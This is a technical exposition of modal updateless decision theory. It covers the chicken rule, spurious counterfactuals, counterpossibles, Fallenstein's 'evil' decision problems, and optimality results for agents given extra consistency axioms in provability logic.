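Benson-Tilsen concludes that only one kind of search guarantees the best payoff whatever the actions pay. It starts every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol ∞ that ranks above all payoffs. For the proof, take the action with the lowest first guess and suppose that some possible payoff is higher. If another action pays that amount, it dominates the first action, and the agent never takes the first action, however much it pays. (This requires a third, still higher payoff for the first action. If payoffs have a maximum, there may be none, which is why the third row also succeeds. The action that wins ties can safely start with the second-best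 payoff.)

### Playing chicken

No action yields ∞, so a proof that an action yields ∞ can only come from a proof that the agent doesn't take it. An agent that starts every list with ∞ will therefore take an action that it can prove it doesn't take. Nesov proposed this as an explicit rule in 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule became known as playing chicken with the universe, and it is the extra rule in Slepnev's agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

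Under the rule, each action has exactly one provable payoff. If PA proved both an action's true payoff and a different one, such as 42, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the action. The rule makes such a proof impossible as long as PA is sound.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent checks whether the rule applies to taking the five, then whether it applies to taking the ten, and compares payoffs only if it applies to neither.

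| Level | □¬a₅ | □¬a₁₀ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | takes the five, by the rule |
| 1 | false | true | takes the ten, by the rule |
| 2 | false | false | compares 5 with 10 and takes the ten |
| 3 | false | false | compares 5 with 10 and takes the ten |

By level 2 the agent has taken each bill once, so only the genuine conditionals are still provable.

Modal UDT has no such rule, but its best-first search has much the same effect, because it tests every action against the best outcome before considering any worse one. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search ends before reaching any worse outcome. The agent must then take a different action that provably leads to the best outcome, because taking the rejected one would mean that PA had proved a falsehood.

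An agent that finds "if I take the five, I get 1,000" takes the five and thereby refutes the conditional. If it instead finds "if I take the ten, I get 0", it does not take the ten, so nothing refutes the conditional. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses the term "spurious counterfactual" only for the second case, where the evaluation is too low and is provable only because it is self-fulfilling.

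Slepnev originally wrote in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* that his agent's design makes spurious conditionals unprovable, and he left the proof as an easy exercise. Fallenstein replied that this was not quite true. Suppose the agent tries the ten before the five. It first tests whether a₁₀ → u₁₀ is provable, and it is, so PA proves that the agent takes the ten. PA then also proves that the agent doesn't take the five, and therefore proves the spurious a₅ → u₁₀. This does no harm, since the agent already gets the best outcome. Fallenstein corrected the claim to say that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. Slepnev agreed, and his post now claims only that spurious conditionals never lead to a suboptimal outcome.

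An agent that finds no spurious counterfactuals can still fail. The earlier agent whose reward depended on the consistency of PA took each action at some level, so PA could not prove that it rejects either one, but it still got the worse outcome.

The explicit rule has one advantage over best-first search. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein points out that without the rule, PA may not be able to identify a single outcome for an action. In her example with the two bills, PA proves, for every payoff, that taking the five yields that payoff. The agent loses nothing by this, but someone who wants to know what taking the five would have yielded can't find out from the proofs.

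### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with playing chicken, because the agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge. But a general argument suggests that agents of this kind need something like it. Consider an agent that never takes a certain action after learning that PA proves it won't, whatever else it learns. PA can derive this from the agent's program, so PA proves "if it is provable in PA that the agent doesn't take the action, then the agent doesn't take it". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action. The argument doesn't depend on the action's utility, so the agent forgoes the action even when it is by far the best option.

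Benson-Tilsen called his result "some small evidence" that an agent that knows all logical consequences of its beliefs cannot avoid crippling its self-knowledge. He saw this as a reason to study logical uncertainty, meaning reasoning by agents that do not know all those consequences. The loss of self-knowledge is limited, since in the table above PA+1 proves that the agent takes the ten, although PA does not.

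He also asked whether an agent that could edit its own source code would delete the rule. Best-first search has no separate rule to delete, although an agent might still want to change its search order. The formal models can't settle this, because their agents output an action and cannot change their programs.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule can be bypassed. Its example is an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. A brain scan might let us prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving anything about its choice. We can also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. Choosing 10 therefore implies a contradiction, so we can prove that it would yield any payoff. The post claims that this doesn't trigger the rule, because the agent never proves that it won't take an option, only facts that correlate with its choice.

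This objection doesn't work against an agent with a halting oracle. If PA proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, then it also proves that the agent doesn't choose 10. The oracle reports that proof and the rule applies. The objection is stronger against an agent with limited time, which might reach the misleading conditional before it combines the two facts. The post's other complaint, which holds with or without an oracle, is that the rule is "a hack" that removes one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals.

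An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has the same problem as evidential decision theory, which cannot evaluate an action of probability zero. Demski, in a comment on Slepnev's post, defended playing chicken because it keeps the conditional probabilities well defined. Benson-Tilsen was less sure that the rule carries over to probabilities. In a framework by Christiano and colleagues for assigning probabilities to logical statements, a rule to take any action of probability zero might give that action only an infinitesimal probability.

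A conditional probability can also be well defined and still useless. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset, so the best action looks worse than it is.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability. They write that one good way to implement this is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of its choice, a probabilistic analogue of playing chicken. An agent that often plays similar games can then learn from experience what each action yields, but it learns what the action yields when nobody expects it. In their example, an interviewer for a security guard job can read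 the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might go unpredicted and be profitable, whereas the interviewer would see a policy of stealing in the code and reject the applicant.

Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post had already suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting randomly, purely as an aid in proofs. Slepnev objected that all copies of the agent would then have to draw correlated random numbers, which is unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

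### Counterpossibles

Playing chicken stops PA from ruling out the other actions, but it doesn't settle what "if the agent had taken the other action" means. A deterministic program has only one possible output, so it is logically impossible for it to return another. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that decision theory needs a way to evaluate such conditionals and that no suitable method exists.

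Some counterpossibles seem meaningful. Soares and Fallenstein's example uses P = NP, the open conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems right that internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, and this would still seem right after someone proved that P ≠ NP. But in pure logic, anything would then follow from P = NP, including that cryptography is safe.

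The orthodox view in philosophy doesn't distinguish between counterpossibles either. As *Against Vacuism* explains, this view counts a counterfactual as true if its consequent holds in all the relevant worlds where its antecedent does. An impossible antecedent holds in no world, so every counterpossible is trivially true. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, gives two examples against this. He counts it as true that if an algorithm could decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid, then an algorithm could also decide the halting problem. But he counts it as false that an algorithm could then also decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. Both examples are counterpossibles because no algorithm can decide validity in first-order logic.

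Material implication has the same defect as the orthodox view, and asking for proofs cures it only while PA cannot refute the "if" part.

Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt at a better account uses a graph. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Causal decision theory treats the copy's action as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected value of 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Soares and Fallenstein's graph has a single node for the output of the shared algorithm, which determines both players' actions. Setting the node to "cooperate" yields 2 and setting it to "defect" yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

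But nobody knows how to construct such a graph from a description of the world. The method would have to recognise the same algorithm written in another programming language and handle an opponent that copies the agent only 80% of the time. It is also unclear how a change in one algorithm's output should affect other algorithms that merely correlate with it.

The second attempt uses proof search, so it doesn't require finding the agent's copies first. Its algorithm is essentially the same as modal UDT's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the algorithm finds no proof that either action yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperation yields 2, so it cooperates.

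The algorithm can give the wrong answer when one uses it to find the best action for a different program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it outputs Med, because PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore that returning Med would yield 3.

This error cannot occur when the algorithm evaluates itself, because it would then act on its answer and refute the proof. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein call this protection "self-referential trickery". The constant program returns Low whatever anyone concludes about it, so nothing exposes the mistake. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program has to be before "what if it had chosen High?" makes sense, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

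Even a conditional that is not spurious can be implausible. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and action 2 if not.

| Level | Does "action 1 yields 10" count as provable? | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
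| 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | no | 2 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where it gets 0, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. PA doesn't prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, so this conditional is not vacuous. Yet PA is consistent, and one would expect action 1 to have given it 10.

The post traces the problem to a backward inference from the agent's action to its proof search. If the agent took action 1, the search must have succeeded, and in PA this implies that PA is inconsistent. The search causes the action, and causal reasoning would cut the link between them before working out the action's consequences. The post concludes that logic does not yet have a good analogue of that operation.

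Garrabrant's conjecture, the one in the title, relied on proof length to tell genuine conditionals from spurious ones. The example also counts against this use of proof length. If the agent searches only proofs up to some length, PA has a short proof that action 1 does not yield 10, and every proof that it does yield 10 is longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would have found that proof and taken action 1.

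## Fair decision problems, and why every decision theory fails one

Modal UDT can fail when an outcome depends on a fact that PA cannot settle, such as PA's consistency. A better decision theory might avoid such failures, but no theory can obtain the best possible outcome in every world if a world may reward agents simply for being a certain program. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post by drnickbone on the forum LessWrong, gives an example for timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT in which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined the output of every simulation of itself. A predictor leaves a box empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT, and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it.

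Few people would count this loss against TDT, because a TDT agent gets nothing from the box whatever it chooses. It seems more reasonable to require a decision theory to get the best outcome only in *fair* problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. But for every decision theory there is a fair problem in which a very simple rival does better.

### Same action, same outcome

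Fallenstein's formal version of fairness compares two agents in the same decision problem. A problem P is *provably extensional* if

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a and b are lists of action variables. Whichever two agents we substitute for a and b, PA then proves that they get the same outcome if they take the same action.

The condition holds whenever the action variables occur only outside boxes. P(a) and P(b) are then the same Boolean combination applied to a and to b, and any boxed formulas they contain are closed and therefore identical. This makes the condition a propositional tautology, which GL proves. Newcomb's problem in the form (a₁, ¬a₁) is therefore fair, and so is the world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. In a fair problem, an action leads to the same outcome for every agent that takes it, though it may be hard to find out what that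 outcome is.

Conversely, we can rewrite every provably extensional problem so that the actions occur only outside boxes. For a genuine agent with two actions, GL proves

Pⱼ(a) ↔ [a₁ ∧ Pⱼ(⊤, ⊥)] ∨ [a₂ ∧ Pⱼ(⊥, ⊤)].

Substituting the constant agent (⊤, ⊥), which always takes action 1, for b in the fairness condition shows that any agent that takes action 1 gets what this constant agent gets. The same goes for action 2. The formulas Pⱼ(⊤, ⊥) and Pⱼ(⊥, ⊤) are closed, so the problem consists of two facts, the outcome of each action.

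### Why the substitution rule does not make every problem fair

Fairness requires GL to prove the implication (φ ↔ φ′) → (ψ(φ) ↔ ψ(φ′)), which also covers formulas that have the same truth value without being provably equivalent. Provably equivalent formulas are interchangeable even inside boxes, but that rule applies only when φ ↔ φ′ is a theorem, so it doesn't make every decision problem provably extensional.

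Fallenstein's counterexample uses ⊤ and ¬□⊥, which are both true although PA proves only the first. With □p as ψ(p), the implication becomes

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

This simplifies to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which is false by Gödel's second theorem, so GL does not prove it.

The counterexample gives an unfair decision problem. The best outcome occurs if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the second-best occurs otherwise, so P(a) = (□a₁, ¬□a₁). The agents (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥) both take action 1, but only the first gets the best outcome.

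Provable extensionality is also stricter than actual fairness. Suppose a world gives the best outcome to agents that take action 1 and, if PA+1 is inconsistent, also to agents that PA proves take action 1. PA+1 is consistent, so in fact only the action matters. But PA cannot prove this, so the problem is not provably extensional.

### A predictor that simulates someone else

*Problematic Problems for TDT* modifies Newcomb's problem so that the predictor has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, rather than the agent in front of it. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent took only that box. The open box contains $1,000 as usual.

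A TDT agent reasons that the simulation will make the same choice it does, so it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The post also points out that the open box could contain as much as $1,000,000, which would give the CDT agent twice as much as the TDT agent.

The predictor never examines the actual agent, and anyone who took both boxes would get the extra $1,000. By drnickbone's standard, the problem is therefore at least as fair as Newcomb's original.

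Modal UDT has the same difficulty when the predictor simulates modal UDT. The agent's action is provably the same as the simulation's, so it faces the list of payoffs from Newcomb's problem that includes an unobtainable $1,001,000. It takes only the closed box, as calculated earlier, and gets $1,000,000, whereas an agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000.

Some readers of the post suspected an infinite regress, because the simulated agent faces the same problem, so the predictor must also tell it about an earlier simulation, and so on. In provability logic, the fixed point theorem removes this worry.

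### The evil problem

In 2014 Fallenstein formalised drnickbone's idea as what she called an "evil" decision problem. The problem is built around a fixed decision theory T with at least two actions and two preference levels. An agent gets the best outcome if its action differs from the one T takes in this same problem, and the second-best outcome if the actions match. For two lists a and b, let

- F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b)
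- F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b)
- Fⱼ(a, b) = ⊥ for every further preference level j.

Here a stands for the actual agent's action and b for T's.

1. Substitute the formulas F(b, b) for the outcomes in T. Every b in the resulting formulas Tᵢ(F(b, b)) is inside a box, so by the fixed point theorem there is a list B of closed formulas such that GL ⊢ Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for each i.
2. Let the evil problem be P(a) = F(a, B). Exactly one of its formulas is true whatever a is, so it is a decision problem. The variables a occur only outside boxes, so it is provably extensional.
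3. When T faces P, its action A satisfies A ↔ T(F(A, B)). By step 1, B satisfies the same definition. Fixed points are unique up to provable equivalence, so GL ⊢ A ↔ B.
4. T's action therefore provably matches B, and T gets the second-best outcome.

B actually takes one action, and an agent that always takes a different one gets the best outcome. B's loss can be arbitrarily large, because the preference levels don't specify how far apart the outcomes are.

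We can calculate B without solving a self-referential definition. F₁(b, b) means that b differs from itself, so it is equivalent to ⊥, and F₂(b, b) is equivalent to ⊤. Hence B ↔ T(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥), which is what T does in a universe where PA proves that the second-best outcome occurs. T's choice makes no difference in such a universe, so the evil problem penalises whichever action T takes when its choice doesn't matter.

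### The evil problem for modal UDT

Let T be modal UDT with two actions and two outcomes. T searches for proofs in PA and tries action 1 first. The last column shows what an agent that always takes action 2 gets in the same problem.

| Level | First conditional that counts as provable | Modal UDT's action | Modal UDT's outcome | Outcome of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | second-best | best |
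| 1 | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | second-best | second-best |
| 2 | a₁ → u₂ | 1 | second-best | best |
| 3 | a₁ → u₂ | 1 | second-best | best |

Modal UDT tries each action once for the best outcome. Both attempts fail because its action always matches B. From level 2 on, it takes action 1, which provably yields the second-best outcome. The solution is B₁ = □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, and in reality the agent takes action 1. The constant agent therefore gets the best outcome, but PA does not prove this because the claim fails at level 1.

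If we insert this solution into the problem, any trace of modal UDT disappears:

P₁(a) = [a₂ ∧ (□⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥)] ∨ [a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥].

In this world, action 2 leads to the best outcome unless PA is consistent and PA+1 is inconsistent, in which case action 1 does. Someone could define this world without having heard of modal UDT, so a ban on worlds that mention the agent's decision theory would not exclude it.

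The problem also defeats agents other than its target. Suppose we reverse the search order, so that modal UDT tries action 2 first:

| Level | Original agent's action | Reversed agent's action | Reversed agent's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | best |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | second-best |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | second-best |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | second-best |

The reversed agent also takes action 1, because action 2 fails at level 1 and the agent never returns to it. So at least part of the difficulty comes from a question about consistency that PA can't decide, rather than from the agent being the program that the world imitates.

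### Does the failure count against the theory?

Skalse's *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) applies a version of the argument to philosophers' decision theories. An agent must take exactly one of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if a given decision theory, XDT, permits taking it, and contains $2,000 otherwise. Whichever box XDT recommends, its followers get $1,000 less than someone who takes the other box. If it recommends the transparent box, they get $1,000 and the other person gets $2,000. If it recommends the opaque box, they get nothing and the other person gets $1,000.

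Skalse argues that this problem is hard to dismiss as unfair. A better option is available, and the boxes have the same contents for every agent. Setting them up only requires working out what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to use XDT, so nobody has to predict the actual decision maker. Since every agent faces the same boxes, XDT can't be defended the way CDT often is in Newcomb's problem, by saying that people who take only the closed box do better because the predictor has given them better options.

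Randomising doesn't help either. In a second problem from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The TDT agent's best strategy is to pick each box with probability 10%, so the money goes in box 1. Any other agent can work this out and take that box. Adding more boxes can make the TDT agent's chance of getting the money arbitrarily small.

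The main reply in defense of XDT is that its followers could not have done better if it had recommended something else. If XDT recommended the opaque box, that box would be empty. Modal UDT chooses correctly by this measure. If it replaces XDT in the problem, it takes the transparent box whichever action it tries first, and gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Skalse finds this reply plausible but awkward, because a follower of another theory is surely right to take the opaque box, so what is rational would depend on which theory one already follows.

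A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a case that makes the reply more convincing. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent, then fills the closed box as before. Neither theory is singled out. An agent's average payoff depends on its own theory's choice and on the other theory's choice:

| | Other theory takes only the closed box | Other theory takes both boxes |
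|---|---|---|
| Own theory takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory takes both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends taking only the closed box and CDT recommends taking both, so the TDT agent averages $500,000 and the CDT agent $501,000. If TDT recommended both boxes, its followers would average $499,000 less, and if CDT recommended only the closed box, its followers would average $499,000 more. The CDT agent is therefore richer even though its theory gives the worse recommendation. The commenter describes these as problems where "the best I can do is not necessarily the best anyone can do".

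One can also deny that the two agents face the same problem. Several commenters noted that everyone except the TDT agent knows the simulation was of someone else. Skalse makes this precise by distinguishing physically equivalent situations, where the same actions have the same consequences, from epistemically equivalent ones, where the agents also assign the same probability to every proposition. An XDT agent that knows its own theory draws different conclusions from its choice than other agents do, so the situations are only physically equivalent. But requiring epistemic equivalence for a fair comparison also rules out some versions of Newcomb's problem, because two agents who know which theories they follow can each predict their own choice and so infer different contents for the closed box.

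Paul Christiano replied to Fallenstein that the unfairness lies in how much reasoning each agent has to do. To profit from the evil problem by reasoning, a rival must first work out what T does and then draw a further conclusion, so it has to think for longer than T. The problem is in effect a computational question slightly too hard for T. If T learns the rival's decision, it can do equally well. Christiano concluded that the rival does better because it knows something T doesn't, not because it is wiser.

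The modal version confirms this. When modal UDT has the true sentence B₁, "the original agent takes action 1", as an additional axiom, it can prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome, so it takes action 2 and gets that outcome.

The same test also shows why some failures do deserve blame. The evil problem for an agent that always takes action 2 gives the best outcome for action 1 and the second-best for action 2. For a genuine agent, this is (a₁, ¬a₁), the formula for Newcomb's problem. Modal UDT fails its own evil problem because it lacks a fact that an additional axiom could supply. The constant agent also fails its own, but no additional axiom would help it, because it makes no use of what it can prove.

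T can still fail by Christiano's standard, because the informed agent is a new agent with an evil problem of its own. Christiano noticed that Newcomb's problem can be adapted in the same way. In the adapted version, the predictor fills the closed box according to what a UDT agent does after learning that a CDT agent takes both boxes. The informed UDT agent still takes only the closed box, since the prediction is about an agent in its position, and it gets $1,000 less than the CDT agent.

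A different defence accepts that every decision theory does badly on some problems and argues that these problems cancel out. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of TDT and UDT, applies this argument to openly unfair problems. For every world that pays agents $1,000,000 for using CDT, there is a matching world that pays them for using FDT. If we give both worlds the same weight, only the fair problems affect the comparison.

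Extending this argument to evil problems would prove too much. Modal UDT's evil problem gives the best outcome for action 2, and the constant agent's gives it for action 1. Each agent succeeds in the other's problem and fails in its own, so they tie if both problems have equal weight. But the constant agent's evil problem is Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show that modal UDT is better. Breaking the tie requires a reason to give Newcomb's problem more weight. The last question in *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggests one, namely that agents may be more likely to meet predictors that simulate them than predictors that simulate someone else.

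Fallenstein weakened the demand rather than trying to exclude evil problems from the class of fair ones. She let the axioms modal UDT uses in its proof search depend on the problem.

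## How well modal UDT does when it is given enough axioms

In November 2014 Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can get the best outcome in any fair problem if it can assume one suitable true statement beyond the axioms of PA. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had visited MIRI for two days earlier that year, and he, Fallenstein and Soares had proved a version for agents that search only proofs up to some length. Fallenstein recalls in *Third-person counterfactuals* that on the first morning they discussed whether to compare an agent with other agents or with the same agent acting differently. They chose the first because it seemed easier, and were surprised to have a theorem soon afterward.

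### Adding an axiom to PA

Let φ be a closed formula, and let PA+φ be the theory that has φ as an axiom in addition to those of PA. The deduction theorem of first-order logic states that

PA+φ ⊢ ψ if and only if PA ⊢ φ → ψ.

If PA proves φ → ψ, then PA+φ proves ψ, because φ is one of its axioms. Conversely, we can turn a proof of ψ in PA+φ into a PA proof of φ → ψ by putting "if φ, then" in front of every line and filling in the small steps this requires. So GL can express provability in PA+φ even though its box refers only to PA, and we write □ᵩ(ψ) for □(φ → ψ). To add several axioms, we can join them with "and" into one.

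Modal UDT with the axiom φ runs the same search as before, with □ᵩ in place of □. Its action variables still occur only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem applies and we can calculate its action from a table of levels. In the table, □ᵩ(ψ) holds at level n if ψ holds at every lower level where φ holds. A true closed formula fails at only finitely many levels, so a true axiom excludes only finitely many levels from this check.

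Consider again the world that gives the better outcome to action 1 if PA is consistent and to action 2 otherwise. An agent that searched in PA and tried action 1 first ended up with action 2 and the worse outcome. If the agent has the axiom ¬□⊥, which fails only at level 0, we get:

| Level | First conditional that counts as provable | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | worse |
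| 1 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | better |
| 2 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | better |

The bad result at level 0 used to rule out a₁ → u₁ at every later level. Now that result has no effect, so the agent gets the better outcome.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein's theorem states that for every provably extensional decision problem P, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT with the axiom φ gets the best outcome that any agent can get in P.

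We choose φ to describe what each action leads to. Write cᵢ for the constant agent that always takes action i, given by the list with ⊤ in place i and ⊥ everywhere else. For each i, exactly one of the formulas Pⱼ(cᵢ) is true, and we let f(i) be that j. In a fair problem, every agent that takes action i gets outcome f(i), so f is the true map from actions to outcomes. Let φ be the conjunction, over all actions i, of the formulas Pⱼ(cᵢ) with j = f(i). It is closed because the constant agents contain no variables, and it is true by the choice of f. In the world that rewards the consistency of PA, φ simplifies to ¬□⊥, the axiom we just used.

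Let r be the best outcome that f assigns to any action, and let k be the first action in the search order with f(k) = r. Let A and U be the action and outcome formulas of modal UDT with the axiom φ in this problem.

1. No agent gets a better outcome than r. Any agent in fact takes some action i. Extensionality is a theorem of GL and therefore true, so this agent gets what cᵢ gets, which is f(i).
2. If the search reaches outcome r and action k, it stops there. To see this, reason in PA+φ and assume Aₖ. The agent takes only one action, so A ↔ cₖ. By extensionality, it gets the same outcome as cₖ, which is r according to φ. So PA+φ proves Aₖ → Uᵣ.
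3. The search doesn't stop before that. Suppose it stopped earlier, at outcome j and action i. The agent would then take action i, and PA+φ would prove Aᵢ → Uⱼ. PA is sound and φ is true, so the agent would get outcome j, and f(i) would be j. If j is better than r, this contradicts step 1. If j = r, then i comes before k in the search order, but k was the first action with outcome r.

The agent therefore takes action k and gets outcome r. Step 2 uses only the fact that the agent takes exactly one action, not how it chooses. Step 3 rules out harm from spurious counterfactuals.

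The axiom has to be true. In the world that rewards the consistency of PA, an agent that tests action 2 first gets the better outcome using PA alone. If we give it the false axiom □⊥, it can prove that action 2 leads to the better outcome, so it takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome. The agent never derives a contradiction that would expose the mistake, because PA+□⊥ is consistent by Gödel's second theorem.

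A single version of modal UDT can succeed in many fair problems, which keeps the theorem from being trivial. In any one fair problem, the constant agent cₖ also gets the best outcome, and it needs no proofs. The proof of the theorem still works if we replace φ with any true axiom that implies it, because step 2 needs only a proof of φ and step 3 needs only soundness. So for any finite list of fair problems with the same numbers of actions and outcomes, we can take the conjunction of their axioms, and modal UDT with that axiom gets the best outcome in all of them. No constant agent can succeed in both Newcomb's problem and a world that pays more for taking both boxes whatever anyone predicts.

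### Learning what a rival does

Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Suppose that a modal decision theory T takes action i and gets outcome j in a fair problem. If φ is true and PA+φ proves both facts, then modal UDT with the axiom φ gets outcome j or a better one.

PA+φ proves that T takes action i, so by extensionality it proves that T gets the same outcome as cᵢ. It also proves that T gets outcome j, and hence that every agent that takes action i gets j. In particular, it proves that modal UDT gets j if it takes action i. The search therefore stops at outcome j and action i at the latest. If it stops earlier, soundness guarantees an outcome at least as good.

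The original theorem follows if we let T be the constant theory that takes action k. PA already proves which action this theory takes, so the axiom only has to establish that the action leads to outcome r, and the formula Pᵣ(cₖ) is enough for that. With a thousand actions, the agent needs an axiom about only one of them.

Knowing the rival's action isn't always enough. PA proves that the constant agent c₁ takes action 1, yet modal UDT without further axioms can do worse than c₁ in the world that rewards the consistency of PA, because PA can't prove what outcome c₁ gets there. But in the evil problem built against T, an axiom that states T's action is sufficient, because T's action determines the outcome of every action.

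According to a note in Fallenstein's post, the optimality result should also hold for the version of modal UDT that plays chicken. The chicken rule makes spurious conditionals unprovable, so if φ gives the full map from actions to outcomes, the only provable outcome for each action is the true one. The agent then picks the action with the best outcome.

Christiano thought that UDT might be essentially the only decision theory that does at least as well as any rival whose choice it learns. Benson-Tilsen proved a related uniqueness result. His agents choose among finitely many actions with infinitely many possible payoffs, and they learn about the world only by asking whether PA proves that a given action leads to a given payoff. Suppose that such an agent halts whatever consistent answers it receives, and that it gets the highest payoff in every world that simply assigns a payoff to each action.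 Then it must play chicken with every action and, if the chicken rule never applies, take the action with the highest provable payoff. It must play chicken because, as argued earlier, in some world of this kind an agent without the rule would forgo an action however high its payoff.

### Consistency axioms are enough

So far each problem has needed its own axiom. Fallenstein and Herreshoff noticed that a consistency axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ always works if n is large enough. A true closed formula φ holds at every level from some n on, and PA+n proves every closed formula that holds at all those levels. So PA+n proves φ, and ¬□ⁿ⊥ can replace φ as the axiom, as can ¬□ᵐ⊥ for any larger m.

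*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* first credited the fact about closed formulas to an unpublished draft and called it a folk theorem, but a later note pointed out that it is in Boolos's textbook. It follows from the normal form for closed formulas, which Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, calls one of the oldest results in provability logic. Richer modal languages can lack this property. For example, the basic interpretability logic IL adds an operator for comparing theories, and *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) reports that many but not all of its closed formulas are equivalent to formulas of GL.

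We can also calculate how large n has to be. Say that a formula has depth d if it has at most d boxes nested inside one another, so □□⊥ has depth 2. The value of a closed formula of depth d stops changing by level d. To see this, note that formulas without boxes have the same value at every level. If the value of C stops changing by level d, then the value of □C stops changing by level d + 1, because each later level only adds a repeat of a value of C that □C already depends on.

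Replacing action variables with ⊤ and ⊥ adds no boxes, so modal UDT with PA+d gets the best outcome in every provably extensional problem whose formulas have depth at most d. With d = 0, this is the earlier result that PA is enough in worlds without boxes.

In general, no smaller theory on the list is enough. Suppose a world gives the better outcome to action 1 if PA+d is consistent and to action 2 otherwise. The consistency of PA+d is ¬□ᵈ⁺¹⊥, so this world has depth d + 1. An agent that searches in PA+d and tries action 1 first takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome. The table for this case is the one for PA and ¬□⊥, shifted down by d levels.

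The hierarchy has no top, because Gödel's second theorem applies to every PA+n. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, verified this theorem in the proof assistant Lean. As far as they know, theirs is the first complete verification that stays within arithmetic. It covers every consistent theory that includes a certain fragment of PA with restricted induction and whose axioms a program can recognise. Each PA+n is such a theory, so it cannot prove its own consistency, which is the axiom that PA+(n+1) adds.

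### Beating an evil problem

The evil problem against PA-based modal UDT gives the best outcome to any agent that acts differently from the PA-based agent on that problem. With two actions and two outcomes, the PA-based agent takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and action 1 from level 2 on. Suppose a second agent with the same search order and ¬□⊥ as an additional axiom faces this problem.

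| Level | PA-based agent's action | First conditional that counts as provable in PA+1 | New agent's action | New agent's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | second-best |
| 1 | 2 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | best |
| 2 | 1 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | second-best |
| 3 | 1 | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | best |
| 4 | 1 | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | best |

At level 1 the new agent has no earlier level to consider, so it takes action 1 again. This gets it the best outcome, because the PA-based agent has just switched to action 2. Because action 1 succeeded, a₁ → u₁ is still provable at level 2, so the agent takes action 1 there too, but it no longer works. At level 3 the agent switches to action 2, which leads to the best outcome there and at every later level. So in reality the agent takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

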